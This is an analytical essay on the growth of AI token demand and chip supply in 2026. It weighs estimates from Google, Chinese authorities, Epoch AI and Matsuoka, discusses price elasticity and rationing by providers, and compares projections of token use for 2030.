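In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) studied an hour of a real service's peak traffic in one region. They sorted requests by input length and sent each group to its own chips. This roughly halved the number of chips needed, mainly because short requests no longer waited behind long ones and could run in much larger batches. Short requests made up over 70% of the traffic and used less than 20% of the chips. Long requests made up less than 9% and used over 60%, so each one needed about 26 times as much chip capacity as a short one.

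St. Amant and colleagues asked how many more chips the service would need if traffic grew by 10%. It would need 2.75% more if all the new requests were short and 71.5% more if they were all long. A forecast based on average compute per request would give 10% in both cases.

The percentage growth in compute is the percentage growth in traffic multiplied by the compute each new request uses relative to the average. A short request uses about 0.275 times the average, which is short requests' share of the chips divided by their share of all requests. A long request uses about 7.15 times the average. A 10% increase in traffic adds 2.75% to total compute if the new requests are all short and 71.5% if they are all long.

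The 71.5% figure is correct, but it applies when the extra 10% of traffic consists entirely of long requests. Long requests were less than 9% of the original total, so this would more than double their number. If the number of long requests grew by only 10%, the service would need about 6% more chips.

The researchers also consider a future in which long requests need 100 times as much compute as short ones, and they calculate that 10% more traffic could then require 275% more chips. That can't happen with the same mix of requests. Even if long requests used every chip, adding enough of them to raise total traffic by 10% would require only about 120% more chips. For a 275% increase, long requests would have to start at no more than 3.6% of traffic, so that the extra requests nearly quadrupled their number.

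Agents' token use grew so fast on OpenRouter in 2026 that long requests could plausibly double within months. Many of those tokens take little compute because of caching, but a provider that planned its chip supply from the total number of requests could still run short of capacity within a few months.

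## How fast is total use growing, and how much of that comes from new users?

Google publishes how many tokens it processes, and OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its chips can draw. Neither company publishes a full record of both, so estimates of growth combine token counts with data on computing power, mostly from different companies. Most recent token counts have grown roughly five- to tenfold in a year. Computing power has grown more slowly, with the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripling in 2025 and OpenAI's growing about 4.5-fold.

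### Google's token counts

Google's monthly total covers all its platforms, from search summaries to the Gemini app, and probably also the requests of outside developers. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, lists four of the company's announcements. (Satoshi Matsuoka is a computer scientist at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute.)

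| Month | Tokens per month | Growth rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49-fold a year |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 11-fold a year |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 4.7-fold a year |

Google's monthly token total grew 6.7-fold from May 2025 to May 2026, which Google rounds to seven. The growth rate fell steeply over the two years, mainly because the total started so low. The absolute increases still got larger. The monthly total rose by about 160 trillion tokens each month in the summer of 2025 and by about 270 trillion each month the following winter. In May 2026 Epoch AI put Google's growth at around tenfold a year, which fits the summer better than the winter.

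Customers' use of Google's API, measured in tokens processed per minute, grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at a fairly steady 1.4- to 1.5-fold a quarter. The rate rose from 7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Google, 2025) to more than 10 billion in the fourth, according to the earnings call that the investor Tunguz quotes. It reached nearly 32 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to a statement by chief executive Sundar Pichai in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) puts the rise over the previous quarter at 40%, so the second-quarter rate was about 23 billion.

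If the monthly total includes API traffic, the API accounted for about a quarter of Google's tokens in October 2025 and about a third in May 2026. The rest, which comes from Google's own products, grew from about 1 quadrillion to 2.2 quadrillion tokens a month, a rate of nearly fourfold a year. API use, which customers pay for, grew somewhat faster, at nearly fivefold a year over roughly the same months.

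### China and the world

*Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by China's National Data Administration of more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. This 1,400-fold rise in about two years brought China's use to about 4.3 quadrillion tokens a month, more than Google's.

The trackers that Matsuoka cites put Chinese use at about 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 and near 180 trillion in February 2026, which is growth of about 15-fold a year. The official figure for a month later is about a fifth lower, which implies growth of about eightfold a year from the same starting point. Token counts also depend on the kind of content. A ten-second generated video takes about 350,000 tokens, roughly as many as the average ChatGPT user would use in ten days on the earlier estimate of 33,000 a day. A country's token count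 can therefore jump when people make more video, even if nobody asks more questions.

The research newsletter Exponential View estimates worldwide use at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day, according to Epoch AI. That is four times Google's traffic, and the estimate has grown around tenfold a year. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) lists two similar figures: the memory maker SanDisk's estimate of 150 quadrillion tokens for 2026, or about 410 trillion a day, and a total near 370 trillion a day from a tracker that the investment firm I/O Fund cited in July.

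Google's 105 trillion tokens a day in May and China's 140 trillion in March add up to about 245 trillion. On the first and last of these estimates, that leaves 125 to 200 trillion for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and everyone else, which is believable. Goldman Sachs forecasts 24-fold growth to 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, which implies about 5 quadrillion a month in 2026, or 165 trillion a day. That is less than the total for Google and China alone, so either Goldman's base is too low or it defines tokens more narrowly.

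SanDisk's figure does not directly corroborate Exponential View's, because the two companies count different things. SanDisk estimates the tokens that AI systems generate, based on what the world's infrastructure could produce. Exponential View estimates tokens processed, which include input. If models read eight tokens for every one they write, as in Epoch AI's model of a general request, only about 50 trillion of the 440 trillion tokens processed a day would be generated, and the two estimates would differ about eightfold.

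### Counting chips instead

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer in September 2026 to estimate how much computing power the largest developers use for research, training and inference. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company has disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how power is converted into H100 equivalents (H100e).

1. It starts from the 0.6 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2024 and the 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and allows for rounding.
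2. It gives a 90% chance that these figures cover only computing equipment. In the other 10% of cases it divides them by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 to remove cooling and other building loads.
3. It assumes that OpenAI added chips in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, half a quarter to two quarters earlier.
4. It divides the power by what each type of chip needs, about 1,450 watts for an H100 with its share of the server and networking and 2,090 watts for a GB200. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it delivers roughly 1.8 times as much computing power per watt.

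Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their likely ranges, and publishes the median and an interval containing the middle 90% of results (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 (interval 276,000 to 485,000) and 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (1.25 to 2.19 million). Its power capacity grew 3.2-fold that year, and more efficient chips raised the growth in computing power to 4.5-fold.

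Epoch AI checked its power-based estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided by the price of chip time. This gives 1.64 million H100e for 2025, almost the same as the power method, and 506,000 for 2024, nearly a third higher, so computing power grew only 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for specific dates, while the spending method requires guessing how spending changed within each year. The intervals overlap, and both growth rates are plausible.

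The other developers disclose less, and Epoch AI's intervals for Google and Meta are especially wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
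| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which implies 5.7-fold growth in 2025. That rate is shaky because the 2024 estimate comes from reported spending, while the 2025 estimate rests on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, guessed Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing grew only 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion.

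### Why tokens grow faster than chips

Some of the difference comes from comparing different companies and different kinds of work. Exponential View's estimate covers the world's tokens, while the 4.5-fold growth is for one company's chips, about half of which were used for research in 2025. The world's stock of chips is not a better match for the token estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and many other things that do not produce chat or code.

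Each token also takes less work than it did a year ago. Matsuoka assumes that the data a chip has to move per token falls by 30% to 45% a year, through better software, compressed models and a shift to smaller ones. At that rate, Google's 6.7-fold growth in tokens would need 3.7 to 4.7 times the chip capacity, which is close to the growth of OpenAI's fleet. Matsuoka chose the 30% to 45% range partly to fit falling prices, but prices also fall when providers accept lower margins.

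Models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens grew from 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January 2026 to 41% in June. In late May, a million output tokens cost $25 to $30 on Anthropic's Opus models and $0.09 to $0.18 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Price doesn't directly measure compute, but a developer who moves a job from Opus to Flash probably uses several times less compute per token. Google doesn't say which models produced its 3.2 quadrillion tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from small ones.

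The effect of caching is harder to estimate. Suppose that half of 100 tokens come from a cache in one year, and 85% of 1,000 tokens do a year later. Tokens grow tenfold, but if a cached token takes 10% as much compute as a fresh one, compute grows only 4.3-fold. Aun and colleagues calculate a much higher figure of 64% for cached input tokens when a small model writes a 420-token answer, because they include the repeated look-ups of stored results. At 64%, compute in the example grows 8.5-fold, so caching does little to slow its growth. The percentage depends on the length of the answer, and the same formula gives about 30% for a 100-token answer. Agents that take many short steps therefore gain more from caching than chatbots that write long replies.

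Token use can also grow faster than the chip stock for a while because the counted tokens occupy few of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips could process 65 to 180 billion tokens a second, depending on input length, while Exponential View puts the world total at about 5 billion. Spare capacity is much smaller than this gap suggests, because real services run larger models, keep chips free for busy hours and use many chips for research. But a provider that shifts research chips to customers can serve more tokens without adding chips.

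### Is underlying demand growing more slowly?

In a July 2026 paper, Matsuoka argues that the public token counts make demand look stronger than it is. He reads them as showing 4- to 7-fold growth a year and puts underlying growth at 2- to 3-fold. He gives five reasons for the difference but doesn't estimate how much each one contributes, so the lower range is a judgement.

His first reason is that companies push AI on people who did not ask for it, as Google does with search summaries, so the counts partly measure product decisions. Those decisions do account for part of Google's total use, but they do not explain its growth. Use of Google's own products grew more slowly than use of its API between October 2025 and May 2026, so leaving those products out would raise the growth rate.

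Matsuoka also points out that some growth on OpenRouter comes from developers who used to buy directly from the model companies. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of global inference, and switching suppliers doesn't change the world total. His point about subsidies is harder to test because nobody has published how much of China's use depends on them. Chinese providers have sold tokens below cost in a price war, and some of that use would disappear at higher prices, but it still counts as compute demand at current prices.

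The best-supported objection concerns re-reading. Agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people, and much of that is text the model has already processed. Matsuoka calls these the lowest-value tokens and expects firms to eliminate them first. The objection applies to most agent tokens on OpenRouter, where more than 85% came from a cache in August. But eliminating them would save less compute than the token counts suggest, because cached tokens take less compute to process. Matsuoka also counts the removal of unnecessary tokens as an efficiency gain, and elsewhere he subtracts an efficiency gain of 30% a year from token growth. Lowering token growth for re-reading as well risks counting part of the same saving twice.

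His last reason is that agents spread quickly from February 2026, so growth rates from the middle of the year may reflect the period when agent use was rising fastest. Companies also tend to publish token counts when the numbers are impressive. He adds that many firms began to cut back in the second quarter, after some had used up a year's AI budget in a few months. In one survey, about 60% of enterprises reported limiting their AI spending. Matsuoka asked for two quarters of data from after this change before anyone drew conclusions.

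The data for the first of these quarters do not show a slowdown. Google's API use rose 40% in the third quarter. OpenRouter handled just over 31 trillion tokens a week in late May and about 60 trillion in August, counting only the traffic it could assign to people or to agents. Both are gross counts published by companies with a commercial interest in them, and much of OpenRouter's growth was cached text. They are still evidence against the view that firms' efforts to economize had already slowed total use, since economizing on that scale should have been visible in these counts.

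Matsuoka suggests measuring demand in dollars as well as tokens, and the results are mixed. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in the second quarter (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 103% in the third. Both rates are well below the growth in Google's tokens, though Google Cloud also sells storage and other services that have little to do with AI. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic probably took some of that revenue from competitors, so the market as a whole would have grown more slowly.

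He also takes the decisions of Meta and xAI to rent out some of their chips as a warning that they expect to need less computing power themselves. However, xAI was planning to expand another site to about 1.4 million H100e when it rented its first large data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during 2026, which suggests that other firms wanted the chips. Public counts also miss AI that firms run on their own machines, which Matsuoka expects to grow, so they may understate use as well as overstate it.

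Growth of 2- to 3-fold may be a fair guess at the growth in demand that would remain if prices rose and budgets tightened. For compute, the figure Matsuoka calculates before his corrections is more useful. If tokens grow 4- to 7-fold a year and each token requires moving 30% to 45% less data, chip capacity would need to grow roughly 2.5- to 5-fold. The estimates of chip growth, from threefold for the world to 4.5-fold for OpenAI, fall within that range.

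### Splitting OpenAI's growth

Dividing Google's token growth by its user growth would not give the growth in use per user, because the two figures cover different groups of customers. The Gemini app grew 1.5-fold in the year to October 2026, from 650 million to a billion monthly users, while API use grew 4.6-fold. Figures for the app alone allow a better comparison. Google reported that the app's queries tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025. Its users had grown less than twofold since March, so queries per user must have risen at least 1.6-fold. The popular image generator probably accounts for some of that rise.

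Splitting OpenAI's compute growth between users and compute per user requires user counts for the same dates as the chip estimates. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published this split, so the results below are rough arithmetic from their figures.

ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users in October 2024 and 500 million at the end of March 2025. If the number grew at a steady percentage rate between those dates, it was about 350 million at the end of 2024. The same method, applied to 800 million in October 2025 and just over 900 million in February 2026, gives about 860 million at the end of 2025. Weekly users therefore grew about 2.46-fold in 2025. Total computing power grew 4.5-fold, so computing power per user grew 4.5 / 2.46 = 1.8-fold.

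That ratio includes research, which doesn't depend on the number of users. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025 and less than half in 2024, but Epoch AI gives no exact share for 2024. If OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and around $5 billion of that went to research and development, about 26% went to inference. The share was probably higher by December, because ChatGPT's users roughly tripled during the year. The table covers several possible shares for the end of 2024 and assumes 50% for the end of 2025.

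| Inference share, end of 2024 | Growth in inference compute (power method) | Growth per weekly user (power method) | Growth per weekly user (spending method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.0-fold | 3.7-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 33% | 6.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 40% | 5.6-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 50% (upper limit) | 4.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |

Shares of 25% to 40% fit the evidence best, and they imply that inference compute per weekly user grew 1.6- to 3.7-fold. The user counts add some uncertainty. These figures assume that ChatGPT had 350 million weekly users at the end of 2024, and they would all be a seventh lower if it had 300 million, or a seventh higher if it had 400 million.

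On a logarithmic scale, new users account for 41% to 52% of the growth in inference compute under the power method and 48% to 64% under the spending method, so growth in users and growth in compute per user mattered about equally in 2025. OpenAI probably used four to nine times as much inference compute at the end of the year as at the start. If compute per user had stayed constant, it would have needed only 2.5 times as much.

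OpenAI had 24 to 38 seconds of H100 time a day for each weekly user at the end of 2024, and about 88 seconds a year later. Messages per user grew about 1.6-fold in the year to July 2025. If they grew at a similar pace through December, compute per message stayed level at the lower end of the range and more than doubled at the upper end, even though serving software improved. Answers with reasoning, images and video are likely reasons for any increase. These figures measure the chips available for inference, not the time they spent on requests. If OpenAI was shorter of chips at the end of 2024 than a year later, part of the increase is spare capacity.

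### What business traffic does to the result

The calculation divides all of OpenAI's inference compute by ChatGPT's weekly users, but much of that compute serves software developers and firms through the API. An ordinary chat answer takes about one second of H100 time and the average user sends three or four messages a day, so most of the 88 seconds must go to something other than short chat answers.

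If business traffic took the same share of inference compute at both dates, compute per ChatGPT user was lower than in the table but grew by the same factor. If the share rose, compute per ChatGPT user grew more slowly. For example, if the share rose from 20% to 40%, compute per ChatGPT user would have grown 1.7- to 2.8-fold under the power method, instead of 2.3- to 3.7-fold, and total compute for business traffic would have grown 11- to 18-fold. These shares are only illustrative, because OpenAI doesn't publish the actual ones.

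The estimates also leave out some business traffic. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's disclosed power capacity probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses for this. Epoch AI's documentation gives 25% of OpenAI's own fleet as a high estimate of the number of these chips. Its article four months earlier gave 25% as the likely figure and 50% as the upper limit.

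Even at 25% of OpenAI's fleet, Microsoft's chips would have increased inference compute by about half at the end of 2025, because all of them do inference. They would have added about 436,000 H100e to the roughly 870,000 that OpenAI itself used for inference. If they also equalled 25% of OpenAI's fleet a year earlier, inference compute per weekly ChatGPT user grew 2.1- to 2.8-fold under the power method. Including Microsoft's traffic narrows the range, but it also makes ChatGPT's weekly users a worse denominator, since many of the people Microsoft's customers serve may never have opened ChatGPT.

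## Will demand keep growing this fast?

Exponential View estimates that the world's token use has grown about tenfold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 10,000, to 4.4 quintillion tokens a day (a quintillion is a billion billion). That is 550 million tokens a day for every person on Earth, 23 times what the average Meta employee used in 2026. Growth has to slow well before 2030. How soon depends partly on how customers respond to cheaper tokens and how fast companies can add chips.

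### When each token takes less compute

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε stays constant and providers pass on every change in their costs, we can calculate total compute in three steps.

1. Use varies as price to the power −ε.
2. Price is proportional to compute per token, c, so use varies as c to the power −ε.
3. Total compute is use multiplied by c, so it varies as c to the power 1 − ε.

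Suppose better software halves the compute per token. With ε = 1.3, use rises 2.46-fold and total compute rises by 23%. With ε = 0.7, use rises only 1.62-fold and total compute falls by 19%. With ε = 1, the extra use cancels the saving. When total compute rises despite the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described the effect for British coal in 1865.

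Efficiency gains add up over the years, but they change total compute much less than compute per token. A tenfold fall in compute per token doubles total compute if the elasticity ε is 1.3 and halves it if ε is 0.7. If the true value is in that range, efficiency gains cannot explain why compute has grown several-fold a year, and they are unlikely to stop that growth. Most of the growth must come from better models, new users and new kinds of use.

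The second step fails when a provider cuts prices by accepting a lower profit. Compute per token then stays the same, so total compute rises in proportion to use. Halving the price would raise total compute 1.62-fold even at ε = 0.7. Anthropic's high margin on serving customers gives it a lot of room for such cuts.

### Measured elasticities

The most careful estimates for language models come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Three of the four economists work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell AI computing. They collected daily token counts and prices from OpenRouter, where several companies often sell access to the same openly published model at different prices. Each of their 32,539 observations covers one provider, one model and one day.

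Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.55 when they simply compared prices and use. That figure is too low, because better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for each provider's lasting advantages and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 are consistent with the data. Total compute falls at the low end of that range and rises at the high end.

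Even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. If ten companies sell the same model and one cuts its price by 10%, it may gain 11% more tokens, all from the other nine, leaving total use unchanged. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper providers automatically, so some of the measured response reflects its routing rules. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They could study only open models this way, since closed models cost almost the same wherever they are sold.

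Other estimates are less direct. a16z studied the same platform and also found that demand responds little to price overall, though some very cheap models attracted so many new tasks that their total use rose. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining that performs useful calculations, collects estimates for rented cloud computers that range from about 0.5 to 1.2. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives 1.42 for AI tokens and treats this as confirmation of the Jevons paradox, but the figure comes from a simulated market in which the price suddenly halves. It depends on the simulation's assumptions about customers, so it cannot confirm how real customers behave.

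| Evidence | Elasticity | Change in total compute if compute per token halves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computers, some customers choosing between fixed and spot prices | about 0.5 | −29% |
| Cloud computers, several groups of machines | 0.63–0.94 | −23% to −4% |
| Language models, providers of the same model | 1.11 | +8% |
| Early Amazon cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | +15% |
| Simulated AI market | 1.42 | +34% |

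### Why the long run may differ

A firm that builds software around a language model cannot redesign the software every time a price changes. The firm may need months to notice that a task has become affordable, test it and get approval. Demirer and colleagues point out that this delayed response can't be measured from day-to-day price changes on OpenRouter.

Lower prices can also make new work worthwhile. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as workloads crossing a threshold. Suppose an insurer has 10 million old claims, and having a model read one is worth 5 cents. If reading a claim costs 8 cents, the insurer has none of them read, and a cut to 6 cents changes nothing. At 4 cents, it has all of them read. A study of the first price cut would therefore find no effect on demand, even though the second has a very large one.

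The size of the long-run effect of price on demand is unknown. Litowitz and colleagues claim that every tenfold fall in cost expands the market for AI by more than tenfold, which implies an elasticity above 1. According to the figures they cite, the price of using a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. If world token use also grows tenfold a year, the elasticity is below about 1, because some of that growth came from models becoming more capable and more people hearing about them.

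Customers also move to better models as prices fall, rather than only buying more of the same one. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price developers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, before discounts for cached text. A forecaster who applies an elasticity to the price of a fixed level of ability will therefore overestimate the fall in compute per token and possibly the rise in use.

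### Demand is outgrowing supply

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year if model size and request length stay the same. The chips' total arithmetic speed grows at that rate. The speed at which they read from memory grows 4.1-fold, which can help for a while with work that memory limits, but in the long run arithmetic speed limits how fast capacity grows. Epoch AI compared this growth in capacity with roughly tenfold annual growth in token demand. If demand matched capacity at the start of a year, it would be nearly three times capacity at the end.

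The comparison exaggerates the gap, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the tokens people use come increasingly from small or efficient models. If the data moved per token falls by 30% to 45% a year, as Matsuoka estimates, the world could serve roughly 4.9 to 6.2 times as many tokens each year as the year before. That nearly keeps up with Google's 6.7-fold growth but falls well short of tenfold growth. Cached text narrows the gap further.

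Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers. There are about 30 million, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If the same share of all engineers, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 10 to 350 trillion output tokens a day. The world's newest Nvidia chips could easily serve the lower figure, but not the upper one if requests were very long. The upper figure also assumes that each engineer spends $300 a day, or about $1 trillion in total over 250 working days. Anthropic's revenue was running at only $30 billion a year that spring, so few employers were paying anything close to that much.

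### How a shortage ends up hidden

When demand grows faster than capacity, providers can raise prices. The less customers respond to price, the more it has to rise to bring demand down to capacity. If demand is three times capacity, the price has to triple at a price elasticity (ε) of 1, but it has to reach 4.8 times its original level at ε = 0.7 and 2.3 times at ε = 1.3.

Most individual customers pay a fixed monthly fee, so asking another question costs them nothing extra. Providers have mostly kept these fees the same and added more expensive plans, and they limit use with quotas. Anthropic reduced quotas during busy hours and encouraged people to use Claude at other times. Providers can also move people to smaller models. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to shift to cheaper ones, which may soon be as good as today's best models.

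In an invented example, a provider uses all of its 100 units of capacity. A year later it has 340 units, while demand at the old price is 1,000. It raises the price by 50%, and with ε = 1 demand falls to 667. Quotas turn away the remaining 327 units, so an outsider would see use rise from 100 to 340 units.

Demand at the old price grew tenfold, but the higher price removed a third of it. An outsider, who sees only that use grew 3.4-fold while the price rose by half, may wrongly conclude that customers don't mind paying more. If the provider switched everyone to a model that takes half the compute per token, its chips could serve 680 units and it would turn nobody away. Token use would then grow 6.7-fold, but some customers would be using a model they hadn't chosen.

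When a shortage ends, served tokens can also jump, because the provider starts to serve people it used to turn away.

### Rationing in 2026

Even companies with huge numbers of chips ran into capacity limits in 2026. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models in June because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. Meta's own large stock of chips did not help because it could not run Google's models on them.

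DeepSeek imposed the strictest known limits on chat users in November. CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026), which draws on IT之家, reports that users could no longer resume a conversation after seven inactive days. DeepSeek also shortened each text input to about 40,000 characters and set a daily limit on requests. Users saw messages attributing the limits to a lack of computing power, though the company made no official statement. The daily limit reduces tasks per user, and the other two reduce tokens per task.

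DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model processed 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 19 to 25 October, nine times the previous week's total. That doesn't measure the load on DeepSeek's own machines, since other companies can also run its open models. Developers may also have switched to it from rivals. Still, the jump suggests how quickly demand can exceed a provider's supply of chips. DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, but part of it may not open until late 2027 or early 2028.

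Short text answers take so little chip time that OpenAI could lift its limits on them for free users, even during the shortage.

Chip sellers and buyers still described a shortage in the autumn. Fakti.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI охлади свръхочакванията на производителите на чипове* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought supply lagged behind demand in the short term. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the same of her company's chips. But Altman also warned that several chipmakers were counting on orders from the same few customers. Su has chips to sell, and Altman has reason to want chipmakers competing for his orders, so the rental market is a useful check on their claims.

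### Signs that the shortage is easing

In *AI*, a newsletter post of 30 November, Parekh (2026) collects rental prices from The Information, the research firm SemiAnalysis and others. SpaceX cut its hourly price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in smaller clusters from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. An index of rental deals put the price of the newer B300 chip 24% below its mid-October level, and the older H200 had fallen 16% since early November.

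Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, but these are a small share of its chips, and it may be replacing old ones with better ones. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* is a little more worrying for chip sellers, because brokers told its reporters that some AI start-ups seemed to have rented more servers than they needed.

None of this shows that the world has enough chips. Rents for Nvidia's B200 were still 48% higher in late November than in late August, even after falling about 9% from their peak. New US rules also stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which could free chips for American customers while making the shortage in China worse. DeepSeek's limits and SpaceX's price cuts therefore don't contradict each other.

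Parekh treats the rise in B200 rents as support for the Jevons effect because Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% over the same period. This is weak evidence, since demand for chips could have risen for other reasons, such as new agents or more capable models, and nobody knows what rents would have been if token prices had not fallen.

### Can supply keep growing?

Epoch AI's 3.4-fold annual rate extends a recent trend. Matsuoka instead adds up announced construction, which would raise the world's capacity only about 2.6-fold by 2029, or 1.4-fold a year. Matsuoka's figure is probably too low, because companies will announce more projects before 2029. Epoch AI's method is clearly biased upward, because four years of 3.4-fold growth would mean 134 times today's capacity, which would need funding and electricity.

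Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* reports that investors had become much less willing to lend to the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Bonds that one of them, CoreWeave, issued in September were trading at 67 cents on the dollar by November. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, can still borrow, and might benefit if their weaker rivals built fewer data centres. Voters in the US midterm elections also strongly opposed data centres near their homes.

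Memory chips are another obstacle. Matsuoka estimates that they make up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and the contract price of ordinary computer memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Higher hardware costs also slow demand if providers pass them on.

### Four ways to project 2030

SanDisk estimates that the world's AI infrastructure could generate about 10 quintillion tokens in 2030, up from 150 quadrillion in 2026. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tokens people would want. According to TechRadar, SanDisk has not published its assumptions and describes the figures as illustrative. It also hopes to sell storage for the cached text that agents re-read, so a high figure suits its business.

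Goldman Sachs forecasts 120 quadrillion tokens a month, or 1.4 quintillion a year, and expects agents to drive most of the growth. The bank earns fees when companies raise money, including for data centres, so it has some incentive to be optimistic. But its forecast is about a seventh of SanDisk's, because SanDisk starts from 2.5 times as many tokens in 2026 and assumes 67-fold growth, 2.8 times Goldman's 24-fold. If Goldman also counts input tokens, which SanDisk leaves out, the real gap is wider.

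A third method estimates token use from electricity use. Litowitz and colleagues use a projection, which they attribute to the International Energy Agency, that AI in the United States will use 165 to 326 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2028. They divide the upper figure by 0.0005 watt-hours per token and get about 650 quadrillion tokens. If electricity use kept growing at the same rate for two more years, the range would be 0.5 to 1.5 quintillion tokens in 2030. The agency advises governments and has no obvious reason to want a high figure.

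Leaving out the rest of the world makes this estimate too low, and treating all AI electricity as inference makes it too high. The largest problem is that it holds energy per token at the 2024 level. If energy per token fell by 30% a year until 2030, the same electricity would produce 4.5 to 12 quintillion tokens.

A forecaster can also start from the work that AI might do. Suppose that in 2030 AI does as much work as 350 million people, about a tenth of the world's workers, and that each person's daily work takes 10 million tokens. That many tokens would cover five of the 40-step agent tasks described earlier, and it is less than half of what the average Meta employee used in a day. Over 250 working days, the total is about 0.9 quintillion tokens a year. But there is little evidence on how many tokens a day's work takes. At 1 million tokens the total would be 0.09 quintillion, and at 100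 million it would be 9 quintillion.

| Method | Main assumption | Tokens in 2030 | Growth in tokens per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | The industry builds, powers and fills enough data centres | 10 quintillion | 2.9-fold |
| Goldman Sachs | Agents spread steadily | 1.4 quintillion | 2.2-fold |
| US electricity, 2024 efficiency | Electricity use keeps rising at the projected rate | 0.5–1.5 quintillion | 1.3- to 1.5-fold |
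| US electricity, energy per token down 30% a year | The same, with steady efficiency gains | 4.5–12 quintillion | 1.8- to 2.1-fold |
| Work done by AI (invented figures) | A tenth of the world's work, 10 million tokens a day | 0.9 quintillion | not applicable |

All the methods imply much slower growth than in 2026. Their estimates range from about 0.5 to 12 quintillion, which is far too wide for a company to use in deciding how many chips to buy.

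Converting tokens to compute widens the range of estimates again. Goldman's 24-fold growth in tokens would need 12.5 times as much compute if compute per token fell by 15% a year, 5.8 times as much if it fell by 30%, and 2.2 times as much if it fell by 45%. Matsuoka considers all three rates and thinks the slowest is possible because one of the main techniques for reducing compute, compressing the results a model stores for earlier text, is close to its theoretical limit.

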